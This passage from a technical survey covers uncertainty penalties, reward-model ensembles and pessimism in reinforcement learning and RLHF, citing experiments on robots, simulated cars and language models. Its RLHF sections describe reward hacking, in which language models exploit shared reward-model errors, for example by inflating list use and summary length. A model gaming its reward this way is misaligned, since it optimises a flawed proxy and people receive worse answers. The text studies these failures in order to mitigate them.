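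Subtracting a reference leaves the scale of the rewards undetermined. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that comparisons show which behaviour is better but not how large the rewards are. Tripling all returns under the bad hypothesis increases B's disadvantage there from 16 to 48 and turns its average advantage of 2 over A into a disadvantage of 1.2, so even a risk-neutral agent would switch from B to A. PG-BROIL's experiments with learned rewards limit this effect by scaling every sampled vector of reward weights to the same length.

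### Ensembles of reward models

Nobody can write down a reward function for a good answer in a conversation. Developers of language models therefore often ask people to choose the better of two answers, then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then train the language model to give answers with high predicted reward. Here, the language model is the policy, the prompt is the state and the answer is the action. Adding a word changes the text in a fully predictable way, so all the uncertainty that matters is in the reward.

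The usual formula for the probability that people prefer answer y₂ to answer y₁ is

P(y₂ preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))),

where x is the prompt and r the predicted reward. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so each reward model can add its own constant for each prompt. As Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*, the minimum over several such models is then meaningless. They add a small training penalty on the square of r(x, y₁) + r(x, y₂), which pulls the two rewards towards opposite sides of zero. In effect, the reference is the average of the two answers.

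An early test of caution in this setting came from Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. A reward model with 7 billion parameters took the place of human judges and labelled pairs of answers. Coste and colleagues trained five smaller reward models on the same labels, with different random seeds, and combined their scores r₁ to r₅ in three ways:

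- the mean;
- the minimum;
- the mean minus β times the variance.

They also flipped a quarter of the labels in some experiments, because human judges often disagree. Their language model had 1.4 billion parameters.

When the language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and the ensemble picked the best, the final score from the large model was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and up to about 75% higher with flipped labels. With a single model, picking from more answers eventually lowered the true score. Using the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing variance prevented this, but using the mean did not when labels were noisy.

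In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the problem without removing it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 for departing from the original language model removed it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance. With flipped labels, disagreement between the reward models grew about 2.5-fold when training used their mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. Under the mean, the language model had evidently been moving towards answers that some of the reward models overrated.

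*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that all three rules are cases of exponential utility. It approaches the mean as λ goes to zero and the minimum as λ goes to infinity. If the rewards are normally distributed, it exactly matches the variance penalty with β = λ/2.

For other distributions, the variance penalty can lower the score too much. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 4 and two give it 0. The mean is 3.2 and the variance is 2.56. With β = 2, the penalised score is −1.9, which is lower than any model's score, while the exponential score with the matching λ of 4 is 0.4. The variance is also hard to estimate from so few models. Hahami and colleagues calculate a relative error of about 71% for five models. They propose setting λ from the penalty for departing from the original model, which would avoid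 tuning it separately, but they concede that the two have different purposes and need not match. Their paper contains no experiments.

### Errors that every member shares

Coste and colleagues' judge was a neural network. Eisenstein and colleagues used human judgements and got less encouraging results. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed within each size. They then fine-tuned five reward models from each one. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles that took less compute because their members shared pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning.

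The 25 reward models for a task were about equally accurate on ordinary test data but diverged on the answers that optimisation selected. Two models with different starting points disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. In a summarisation task using the largest reward models, a larger evaluation model preferred the selected summary to the original language model's in 85.3% of cases with a single reward model, 87.3% with the ensemble that took less compute, and 90% with the more varied ensemble. Both ensembles used the mean of their models' scores, which was usually the best or nearly the best way to combine them. Taking the minimum, a more cautious choice, did worse overall, so most of the benefit came from averaging over varied models rather than from extra caution.

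Even the varied ensembles rewarded some undesirable patterns. After training for helpfulness, about half the answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the human comparisons. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source text. Training for factual accuracy instead produced short summaries with fewer numbers. The ensemble members all scored these changes as improvements, so there was no disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree mainly about closely matched outputs, and extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from their training data.

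Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much such shared errors matter. Let each of J reward models have an error c + u_j, where c is common to all of them and u_j is its own, with all parts independent. Then

variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) (J − 1)/J.

Averaging the ensemble members' scores does not remove the common error c, and c does not affect how much the members disagree. Detecting it requires an outside measure of quality, because the scores would be exactly the same if c were part of the answer's true quality. If a single stronger model provides that measure, random errors in its judgements look exactly like errors shared by the whole ensemble.

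If any two members' errors have a correlation of ρ, the ensemble is worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. At ρ = 0.5, five members are worth 1.7 and no number of members is worth more than 2. Afrin and Shihab also bound the average amount by which the best-scoring of K answers is overrated. Apart from a constant offset, it is at most √(2v log K), where v is the variance of the mean score's error if the errors are normally distributed. With a variance of 1 for each model and 64 answers, the bound is 2.9 for a single model and 2.2 for the five. An infinitely large ensemble gets it down to 2.0, but the bound is back at 2.9 if the language model writes 4,096 answers. More search can therefore use up everything that the ensemble gained. They report that simulations and audits of real reward models agree with the theory.

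Unusual answers can also be penalized whether or not the reward models disagree. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) lowers the reward when an answer's internal features deviate from those of the original model's answers, especially in directions where those answers hardly vary. It measures the deviation from a reference vector, which again has to be chosen. Such a penalty could catch the sudden spread of lists even if every reward model scores them highly, but it would also penalize answers that are unusual because they are better. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) keeps the ensemble and discounts the reward where the models disagree and also where the human judges disagree with each other.

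The measured gains from ensembles come from small models. Coste and colleagues' largest reward model had 1.3 billion parameters, and they call for tests on larger language models. Their gains persisted as they increased the size, and in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments the benefit of varied starting points persisted up to 3 billion parameters. These 2023 results are mildly encouraging, but they don't show how much a penalty on uncertainty would help a much larger and more capable language model, which can search harder for errors in the reward.

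Saving computation also tends to reduce the variety among ensemble members. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) saves computation by using one network with three output layers, and reports less overoptimisation than with a single reward model. But members that share almost all of their network are likely to share errors too. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles protected better against reward hacking when more of the network varied between members than when only the output layer did.

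### Collecting more judgements

If people can still give feedback, uncertainty about the reward is a reason to investigate an option as well as a reason to avoid it. Nabail and colleagues give a simulated robot a bonus for uncertainty until the feedback budget is spent. The robot looks for behaviour that has high predicted reward but on which its reward models disagree, and the algorithm requests comparisons there. This is the behaviour an optimiser would otherwise be most likely to exploit. They report that the robot learned from substantially less experience than with earlier methods. In these experiments, the comparisons were based on the simulator's true reward, so they contained no mistakes, and exploring did no damage.

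Results for language models are less favourable. Afrin and Shihab report that Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that choosing comparisons by how much an ensemble of reward models disagreed about them was no better than choosing them at random.

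## Whether disagreement between models signals danger

Models of the environment can share errors, just as reward models can. A penalty on their disagreement protects the agent only if the real environment is among the plausible models or close to one of them. The models must also disagree wherever they are wrong, and their errors must be related to harm.

### When all the plausible models are wrong

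A posterior spreads probability only over the models the engineer has allowed. If none of them can represent the real environment, the model is misspecified. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the resulting errors model inadequacy and separates them from epistemic uncertainty. With enough data, a single best set of parameters usually emerges, but its predictions can still be bad enough to ruin a plan, even in a deterministic environment. Because more data doesn't help, the only remedy is a more flexible model, which isn't always practical.

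Suppose a car's braking distance in metres is a tenth of the square of its speed in metres per second, so it needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s and 90 m from 30 m/s. An engineer fits straight lines to records of stops from speeds spread evenly between 0 and 20 m/s, with measurement errors of about a metre. The best line predicts 53 m at 30 m/s. With 100 records, the plausible lines' predictions at 30 m/s have a standard deviation of about 1.1 m, and with 10,000 records about 0.11 m. The best line's prediction is 37 m too short in both cases, so the extra data make the agent more certain of a wrong prediction.

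Subtracting a few standard deviations makes almost no difference to such a car. Planning for the worst plausible line or averaging over the worst tenth doesn't help either, because all the plausible lines put the distance near 53 m. Depeweg and colleagues exclude this case in their derivation by assuming that the true parameters come from the posterior.

The bad fit does show in the data. The best line is almost 7 m too low at 0 and 20 m/s and about 3 m too high at 10 m/s. In *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020) look for such errors with heteroscedastic regression, in which the model predicts the size of its own error for each input along with the outcome. They show that this detects errors from model inadequacy that methods for parameter uncertainty miss, and they suggest using both. But the car would have to learn its typical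 errors from the same records, so its error estimate at 30 m/s would also be an extrapolation.

Misspecification also makes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty harder to separate. A model that cannot represent a pattern fits the leftover variation as noise, which adds to the aleatoric term. An agent that penalises only epistemic uncertainty then ignores the only term that could have indicated the problem.

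### Whether the models disagree where they are wrong

Even with a suitable class of models, the agent has only an approximate posterior. Depeweg and colleagues give each network weight an independent normal distribution and adjust these distributions to be close to the exact posterior. A parameter α, unrelated to the α in CVaR, determines how the method measures closeness. Depeweg and colleagues used α = 1 for their policies. As α approaches 0, the method becomes variational Bayes, a common way to train such networks.

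They compared the settings on two small regression problems, the one with data clustered around three input values and one in which each outcome followed one of two curves at random. Their reference was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that they treat as the gold standard. They discarded its first 500,000 samples and kept every tenth of the next 200,000. At α = 1, the network's split between ignorance and noise looked much like the sampler's. At lower values, the network's estimates put more of the variation down to noise, and near α = 0 the part due to ignorance vanished.

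So an engineer could train the same network with variational Bayes, set β = 5, and get an agent that is almost risk-neutral in its behavior. The total uncertainty might still look reasonable, which would make the fault hard to notice. The comparison is based on plots for two problems with a single input. For a large network, the sampler is usually too slow to use as a reference.

Depeweg and colleagues also used the network's uncertainty estimates to select new training data, which tests whether the epistemic estimate points to gaps in the network's knowledge. In each of 150 rounds, they added five points from 50 random candidates. On a problem with a simulated canoe that returns to the start if it goes over a waterfall, selecting points by epistemic uncertainty led to a test log-likelihood (higher is better) of 1.18, compared with 0.57 when selecting by total uncertainty. On the clustered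 data the scores were −1.79 and −1.92, and on the two-curve problem they were about equal. So at α = 1, the epistemic estimate found places where the model had much to learn.

Ensembles are more common in recent systems, and evidence on their calibration is mixed. A predictor is calibrated if events it gives an 80% probability happen 80% of the time. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) tested networks that predict whether a robot's action will lead to an unsafe event while it inserts a USB connector. An ensemble's expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.38 in familiar conditions and 0.30 after they added distracting objects and moved the cable. Their own method had errors of 0.07 and 0.09.

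The same ensemble ranked cases well, scoring 0.88 in familiar conditions and 0.89 in changed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Good ranking is enough for a cut-off if the engineer can set the threshold on cases with known outcomes. A reward penalty must also be the right size in each case, because the agent weighs it against reward, and adjusting the weight λ can correct the penalties only if they are all wrong by the same factor. These figures describe an ensemble that predicts danger rather than transitions, and they come from the developers of a rival method.

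Wang tested four transition models, including an ensemble of three networks, and all four passed a standard calibration test. Such a test averages over many predictions, so a model can pass it and still be overconfident in the few places that a planner selects. In Wang's task, the uncertainty penalty did not work despite good calibration.

### A penalty that did not prevent collisions

The simulated robot has to cross a 10-by-10-metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. It measures distances of up to 5 metres in 32 directions with lidar, a laser range sensor, but doesn't observe how the obstacles move. At each step, the planner draws 50 sequences of ten actions and simulates them in the learned model. It then carries out the first action of the sequence with the lowest cost, which is mainly the predicted final distance from the goal plus λ times a risk term.

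Wang compared four risk terms. The first is the usual penalty on uncertainty about the next states. The second penalises short lidar distances along the planned path, and the third penalises paths on which that distance soon falls below 0.4 m. The fourth comes from a small collision-prediction network that Wang trained on about 50,000 state-action pairs, each labelled by whether the next step ended in a collision. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in a collision, with 200 episodes per setting and the same starting positions and obstacles throughout.

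| λ | Model uncertainty | Lidar distance | Time to collision | Collision predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 4% | 12% | 16% |
| 5 | 34% | 1% | 11% | 14% |

To explain the difference, Wang measured how model uncertainty relates to closeness to an obstacle. Across about 50,000 visited states, the correlation was 0.11. It was 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones. A moving obstacle's path is fairly easy to predict once the robot has seen it, so the models agree there. They disagree more in open areas with little data. According to Wang, the penalty therefore pushes the robot out of open space and into narrow passages.

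Model error also had little to do with collisions. Of the four models, the three single networks had average squared errors between 0.72 and 1.47 on ten-step predictions, but their collision rates were all between 12% and 18%. Increasing the training data for one of them from 25 to 400 episodes cut its error from 3.42 to 1.01 but its collision rate only from 16% to 14%. Wang suggests that hidden factors distort the model's estimates of all the candidate plans in a similar way, and a model that misjudges every plan by the same amount still picks the right one.

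The rise from 26% to 34% is uncertain. It amounts to 16 more collisions in 200 episodes, and treating the two sets of episodes as independent gives a 95% interval for the change of about −1 to +17 percentage points. Wang reports a significance test comparing the uncertainty penalty with the collision predictor, where the difference is clear, but no test for the rise. The data are therefore better evidence that the penalty failed to prevent collisions than that it caused more.

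Wang also doesn't name the model behind the comparison, and the 26% in that comparison matches none of the rates reported for the four models without a risk term (12%, 14%, 18% and 38%). Wang gives no success rates for the different penalties, so some of the safer robots may have reached the goal less often. The paper's many robustness checks, which include other planners, image inputs and a pendulum task, test the claim about model accuracy but not the one about the penalty.

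The comparison also put the uncertainty penalty at a disadvantage. The planner's cost included no penalty for collisions, so with λ = 0 nothing steered the robot away from obstacles. The lidar term supplied the obstacles' currently observed positions and the collision predictor supplied an estimate of what tends to happen near them, while the uncertainty term supplied neither. In MOPO, by contrast, the penalty corrects an estimated return that already includes the reward for whatever the model predicts. Wang shows that uncertainty is a poor substitute for an estimate of danger, but not whether it helps when the agent also has such an estimate.

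It also matters what the models disagree about. Wang penalised disagreement about states, which counts an uncertain position in an empty field as a risk. Depeweg and colleagues penalised disagreement about costs, which ignores uncertainty that doesn't affect the cost. Their penalty would not have helped this robot, because without a collision cost, uncertainty about collisions doesn't affect the predicted cost. With a collision cost, the penalty would at least have counted uncertainty about whether the robot hits something.

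Wang limits the claim to tasks where the agent cannot observe everything and where costs jump, as they do at an obstacle's edge. He writes that uncertainty penalties "behave more sensibly" in fully observed tasks with smooth dynamics. The evidence is also limited to a single simulated task in a workshop paper. But hidden obstacles and sudden damage are common outside the laboratory, so the claim still covers many of the cases in which people want a safe agent.

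### Danger that nobody has recorded

Wang's collision predictor needs recorded collisions. If the records contain none, it will learn that collisions never happen, as the CVaR agents of Löhr and colleagues did. It is therefore unsuitable where even the first failure must be prevented. Lidar distance and time to collision need no recorded failures, but only because designers already know that the danger is collision and have a sensor that measures distance. For an untried drug dose or a new kind of fault in a power plant, there may be neither records of failures nor a sensor that measures the danger.

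Wang advises engineers to test any risk signal against recorded outcomes before they use it, and to reject it if its correlation with them is below 0.3. This is sensible where such outcomes exist, but the main attraction of disagreement between models is that it needs no recorded failures, so the data for the test may not be available. The drawback of disagreement is that it doesn't distinguish ignorance about something dangerous from ignorance about something harmless.

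Shithil and Liu avoid part of this problem by measuring uncertainty about the danger itself. In SEVI, a network called a safety critic estimates the probability that an action leads to an unsafe event, now or later, with later events discounted. It also estimates how much evidence supports that probability. When a robot learning by trial and error proposes an action, the system checks it before the robot moves. If either the estimated danger or the uncertainty exceeds its threshold, a separate recovery policy takes over and steers the robot back to a safer position.

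The experiments tested SEVI on two simulated tasks (pulling the middle block out of a stack and fitting a nut onto a peg) and on a real robot arm that inserts a USB connector. The next table gives the average number of unsafe events during training. SERL is a learning method without a safety layer, and SQRL uses a critic that estimates danger but not uncertainty.

| Method | Blocks | Nut | USB connector |
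|---|---|---|---|
| SERL | 270 | 450 | 56 |
| SQRL | 220 | 358 | 35 |
| SEVI, danger only | 234 | 360 | 32 |
| SEVI, danger and uncertainty | 154 | 310 | 15 |

Using danger and uncertainty together led to 23.5% fewer unsafe events over the three tasks than using danger alone with the same critic, and 31.1% fewer than using uncertainty alone. These percentages imply about 479 events with both signals, 626 with danger alone and 695 with uncertainty alone, compared with 776 for SERL. Adding uncertainty to danger also raised the final success rate on the USB task from 66% to 83%, so the robot did not become safer by doing less. Uncertainty was the weaker signal, as in Wang's experiment, but it still helped when combined with danger.

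Shithil and Liu also checked whether the uncertainty tracks the amount of data. They trained the critic on 10%, 50% and 100% of 200 recorded runs from one region where failures occur, and its uncertainty fell as the data increased. But in changed conditions the critic flagged only 57% of the unsafe runs with the USB connector and 48% of those with the nut. The hardware results come from three sessions of three hours per method.

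SEVI doesn't solve the problem of the first failure, because its critic learns from recorded failures. Shithil and Liu also used 50 successful and 50 failed runs to set the thresholds, and they trained the recovery policy on 150 to 200 human demonstrations per task that started close to failure. A factory that can accept some broken USB connectors can collect such data. For a patient or a power plant, the data would have to come from a simulator or from records of past accidents elsewhere.

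### Uncertainty as a limit on where to trust the model

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) does not use uncertainty to measure danger. In its system, Dyna-SAuR, the engineer defines failure directly, for example as a pole tilting too far, and a learned model predicts whether an action will eventually lead to it. Uncertainty determines only which predictions the system may use. A state-action pair counts as trusted if an ensemble of seven networks leaves little epistemic uncertainty about the next state.

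The system trains a safety filter entirely inside the model. The filter gets a reward of 1 for every step that is both safe and trusted, and −100 if the simulated episode fails or leaves the trusted region, either of which ends the episode. When the agent acts in the real environment, the filter replaces each forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. The new data improve the model, the trusted region grows, and the next filter can permit more actions. In MOReL, by contrast, the trusted region stays the same because the dataset is fixed.

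This design works only if ensemble disagreement indicates where the model is inaccurate. Eisele and colleagues tested this on CartPole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole. They laid two grids of 81 by 81 points across the four-dimensional state space and tried 32 actions at each point, with each of the first five models from one training run. Every prediction in the trusted region was within 0.01 of the true next state. The model was also accurate well beyond the trusted region, so the method's mistakes were to distrust accurate predictions. This is good evidence that ensemble disagreement can indicate model error, although it covers only single-step errors in one simple system.

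In each of ten training runs on CartPole, Dyna-SAuR failed at most once. On CartPole and a simulated two-legged walker, it reduced failures by at least a factor of 100 compared with two established safe learning methods and a model-based method without a safety mechanism. Among the safe methods, it had the highest returns on CartPole and about equaled the better of the other two on the walker. The method without a safety mechanism had higher returns on both tasks.

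The failure counts exclude the initial data. Dyna-SAuR started with 30,000 recorded steps on CartPole and 4 million on the walker, which Eisele and colleagues collected without safety constraints. They used controllers that kept the system roughly stable, but added noise to the actions and replaced every second action with a random one. Few operators would do this to a real machine. Eisele and colleagues point out that logs from any existing controller could replace these data. Unlike the training data for a collision predictor, the logs would not need to contain failures. They would need to show the effects of many different actions, though, and a well-run plant rarely produces such records.

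Both tasks are fully observed, so they don't test the conditions in which Wang's penalty failed. The approach can also still fail when the models are misspecified. With enough records, an ensemble of the straight-line braking models would agree almost perfectly at 30 m/s, and the system would treat that speed as trusted. Its filter would then let the car drive at 30 m/s with only 60 m of clear road ahead.

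## What caution costs in performance

A cautious agent rejects some policies that would have performed well, and one cannot tell which ones from the data alone. Some performance is lost this way even when disagreement between models predicts their errors well. The size of the loss depends on whether one measures it in predicted or real returns.

### The frontier between performance and robustness

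Every policy has an expected return under the best-estimate model and another under the worst plausible model. In the example with three policies, suppose the good model is the best estimate. A then scores 10 and 10, B scores 14 and −6, and C scores 12 and 12. A policy is Pareto efficient if no other policy does better on one of these measures without doing worse on the other. The efficient policies form the frontier between performance and robustness. B and C are on the frontier, but A is not, because C beats it on both measures. If C is unavailable, switching from B to A lowers the expected return by 4 under the best estimate and raises it by 16 in the worst case.

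Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, find the frontier by maximising a weighted sum,

(1 − w) E[R | π, M̂] + w min over M in 𝓜 of E[R | π, M],

where M̂ is the best-estimate model, 𝓜 is the set of plausible models, and the weight w runs from 0 to 1. B scores 14 − 20w, so the agent prefers it to A when w is below 0.2. Xu and Mannor's later method with nested uncertainty sets gives B the same score if the best estimate is right with a probability of at least 1 − w. One can therefore read w as an upper limit on the probability that the best estimate is wrong.

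If only the rewards are uncertain, an algorithm can compute the whole frontier in one pass. As in the percentile problem with normal rewards, the variables are how often the agent takes each action in each state. These frequencies satisfy linear equations, and the best-estimate return is linear in them. The worst-case return contains a minimum over the possible rewards. Xu and Mannor assume that the rewards vary independently between states and are bounded by linear inequalities, so this minimum can be rewritten as a linear maximisation with extra variables. This gives a linear program whose constraints don't depend on w. The program always has a solution at a corner of the region the constraints allow, and the best corner changes at only finitely many values of w. The algorithm starts at one end of the frontier and moves from corner to corner.

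In the simplest case, each reward can vary independently within a distance δ of its estimate r. In the worst case, every reward is then r − δ, so the weighted sum is the ordinary return with each reward reduced to r − wδ. MOPO's penalty has the same form, with an uncertainty estimate in place of δ.

Points between two corners require the agent to choose at random. Grand-Clément notes that the decision then depends partly on a random number generator, which may be hard to explain to practitioners in a field like healthcare.

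Xu and Mannor's numerical example is a machine that wears out. At each stage the operator either replaces it at a known cost or keeps running it, which may increase the wear. The running cost is uncertain, and the range of possible costs widens as the machine wears. With w = 0, the best policy has an expected cost of about 16.8 and a worst-case cost of about 29.3. With full caution (w = 1), the expected cost rises 12% to about 18.8 and the worst-case cost falls 12% to about 25.7. On average, each extra unit of expected cost reduces the worst-case cost by 1.8 units. Because the frontier is convex, the reduction is at least 1.8 for the first extra units and at most 1.8 for the last.

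Xu and Mannor then simulated each policy 300 times with running costs drawn evenly from the possible range. Policies with a low w had the lowest average cost, but they did worse when the most expensive runs received most of the weight. The estimates were right on average because the costs were drawn evenly around them, so caution could only raise the average cost.

In some problems, robust planning hardly changes the outcome. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) compares a policy that is optimal under the best estimate with a robust policy. At one level of uncertainty, the worst-case return is 85.46 for the first policy and 86.62 for the robust one. With an uncertainty set that allows fewer kinds of error, the two worst-case returns are identical to two decimal places.

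### When the best policy needs a memory

The method doesn't carry over to uncertain transitions. In Xu and Mannor's counterexample, the agent starts on one of two roads with equal probability. The first road leads straight to a reward of 10 under the best estimate, but to a junction in the worst case. The second road always leads to the junction. At the junction, the agent can take a safe exit with a reward of 5 or a risky one with a reward of 8 under the best estimate and 4 in the worst case. Best-estimate and worst-case performance have equal weight, so the agent maximises their sum.

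| Choice at the junction | Best estimate | Worst case | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 7.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Always risky | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Safe after the first road, risky after the second | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

The best policy must choose an exit based on which road the agent took. If the agent took the first road, it must be in the bad model, where the safe exit gives 5 and the risky one gives 4. If it took the second, it could be in either model, and the risky exit has the higher sum, 12 against 10. An ordinary Bellman equation cannot represent such a policy, and Xu and Mannor conclude that the general problem may be intractable.

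Considering only simple policies helps keep the search manageable. Scheftelowitsch and Hashemi (2017), in *Multi-Objective Approaches to Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Parameters*, compute efficient policies that don't randomise and compare their worst-case, average and best-case performance.

### Lower predictions, better results

An agent that ignores risk already picks the policy with the highest predicted return under the best estimate, so caution can never raise that prediction. The real return can still improve with caution, because the highest prediction may come from a model error.

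Suppose an agent can choose between a familiar policy, which it knows returns 10, and nine new policies. Its predictions for the new policies have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. If the new policies all have a true return of 9, an agent without a penalty picks one of them 96% of the time. On average, it predicts a return of about 12 and gets about 9.0. With a penalty of two standard deviations on the new policies, the average predicted return falls to about 10.3, but the real return rises to 9.9. If the new policies' true return is 11, the same penalty lowers the average real return from 11.0 to 10.5.

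In the experiments described earlier, caution sometimes improved performance and sometimes reduced it. In 1R2R, risk aversion greatly raised the average score on one robot dataset but lowered it in the currency task. The penalty used by Depeweg and colleagues usually worsened real performance but improved it in one comparison. A frontier computed from models shows only the predicted loss in performance from caution.

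### Is pessimism the best rule?

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, question whether there is a theoretical reason to prefer pessimism. They study a single choice between actions, made from a fixed dataset. They compare rules that score each action by its observed average reward plus α/√n, where n is the number of observations of that action, and pick the action with the highest score. A rule is pessimistic if α is negative, neutral if it is zero, and optimistic if it is positive.

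One way to compare the rules is by their expected loss on the hardest problem with the given numbers of observations. By this standard, every α within a certain range on either side of zero is optimal up to constant and logarithmic factors. This worst-case loss depends mainly on the action with the fewest observations, and no rule can make up for the missing data.

The earlier example had 1,000 observations of a familiar action and one of a rare action. Here the observation counts are the same, but either action can be the better one. The pessimistic rule subtracts the same penalty as before, and the optimistic rule adds it. The table gives the chance of picking the better action.

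| Rule | The familiar action is better | The rare action is better |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | over 99.9% | 2% |
| Neutral | 84% | 84% |
| Optimistic | 2% | over 99.9% |

The equivalence holds only up to constant factors, which can be large. In the worse of the two cases, the expected loss is 0.98 for the pessimistic and optimistic rules and 0.16 for the neutral rule.

Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule does well in every environment. If a rule is optimal in one environment, there is another where its loss is arbitrarily larger than the best rule's. Choosing a rule therefore requires some assumption about which environments are likely.

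A pessimistic rule works well if the data cover at least one good action, which is a plausible assumption, whereas an optimistic rule needs good data on all the bad actions. If a random five of ten actions have plentiful data, the pessimistic rule has the better guarantee for at least 251 of the 252 possible sets of five. Xiao and colleagues also find that pessimism is optimal by a criterion that accounts for how hard it is to predict the best action's value. *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback* (2022) describes pessimism as effective for guarantees relative to a chosen comparison policy, but does not claim to settle the debate.

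Records from competent operators probably fit the assumption, since those operators often take good actions, but records from a random or poor controller may not.

### How a cautious agent stays ignorant

If the data leave out a good action, a pessimistic agent may never discover it, even when it could learn after deployment. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a choice between two slot machines. The dataset contains only plays of the first machine, which pays out half the time. After training, the agent plays 100 rounds. If the penalty on disagreement is large enough, the agent always plays the first machine, whatever the second one pays.

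An agent that maximises its average return over the plausible models, and remembers what it observes, tries the second machine and then settles on the better one. If the second machine pays 10% of the time, ten trial plays lose 4 payouts on average. If it pays 90% of the time, switching to it gains up to 40 payouts. The calculation for trying policy B once had the same structure, and both require that the trial do no lasting damage.

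When an agent can keep collecting data, many algorithms add a bonus for uncertainty instead of penalising it. The agent then tries actions whose value it overestimates, and the results correct the estimates. If it underestimates an action's value, it may not try that action again, so the estimate stays wrong. An agent limited to fixed data cannot run these trials, so the bonus loses this advantage.

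A simple bonus still relies on reward estimates that may be poor. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, shift the agent's attention from reward to uncertainty instead:

r̃(s, a) = (1 − p) r(s, a) + p u(s, a), with p = u(s, a) / u_max.

Here r is the estimated reward, u is the epistemic uncertainty, and u_max is the largest possible value of u. Suppose r = 0.2 and u_max = 4. When u = 2, the agent plans with 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.1, so its plans mostly favor learning. When u has fallen to 0.4, it plans with 0.22, which is close to the estimated reward.

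Ma and Lee prove that, with high probability, the agent's total regret over T steps grows in proportion to √T once T is large, apart from logarithmic factors. Regret at a step is the difference between the best possible value of the current state and its value under the agent's policy. Quadrupling the number of steps therefore roughly doubles the total regret, so the average regret per step shrinks.

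This regret bound guarantees efficient learning but does little to rule out irreversible harm. If a robot destroys itself at step 10, no policy can do better from then on, so its regret is zero at every later step. The agent may therefore satisfy the bound even after an accident its operator would never have accepted.

### Methods without an uncertainty penalty

Ni and colleagues extended the slot-machine idea to larger problems with an algorithm called NEUBAY. It trains 100 models and uses one of them for each whole roll-out. The policy has a memory, so it can adapt to the environment after deployment. NEUBAY does not penalize uncertainty, but it stops a roll-out when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the dataset. Unlike MOReL, it does not penalize stopping, and it uses its value estimate for the rest of the episode.

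The roll-outs have to be long because an agent that simulates only a few steps relies heavily on its value estimate for the rest, and without a penalty this estimate tends to be much too high. With a discount factor of 0.99, the final estimate has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps but only 0.08 after 256. NEUBAY often simulated between 64 and 512 steps. When Ni and colleagues ended roll-outs earlier by setting a stricter limit on disagreement, the average score on D4RL's robot tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

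The tests of NEUBAY covered 33 datasets. NeoRL uses the same three simulated robots as D4RL's standard tasks, but its data cover a narrower range of behaviour. In the Adroit tasks, a robot arm handles objects, and in AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze. The table compares NEUBAY's average score with that of the best pessimistic model-based method.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method |
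|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL robots | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL robots | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

Ni and colleagues call NEUBAY competitive, which is fair for the D4RL robot tasks but generous for AntMaze. Its results vary with the quality and coverage of the data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets, 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, and 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets that covered only a narrow range of behaviour. This broadly fits the theory, since a poor dataset is more likely to have missed the good actions.

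Algorithms differ in many ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of caution. A cleaner test is to add a penalty to NEUBAY and leave everything else unchanged. The next table shows the average scores, excluding five Adroit and AntMaze datasets.

| Penalty weight | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL robots | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL robots | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
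| Adroit | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

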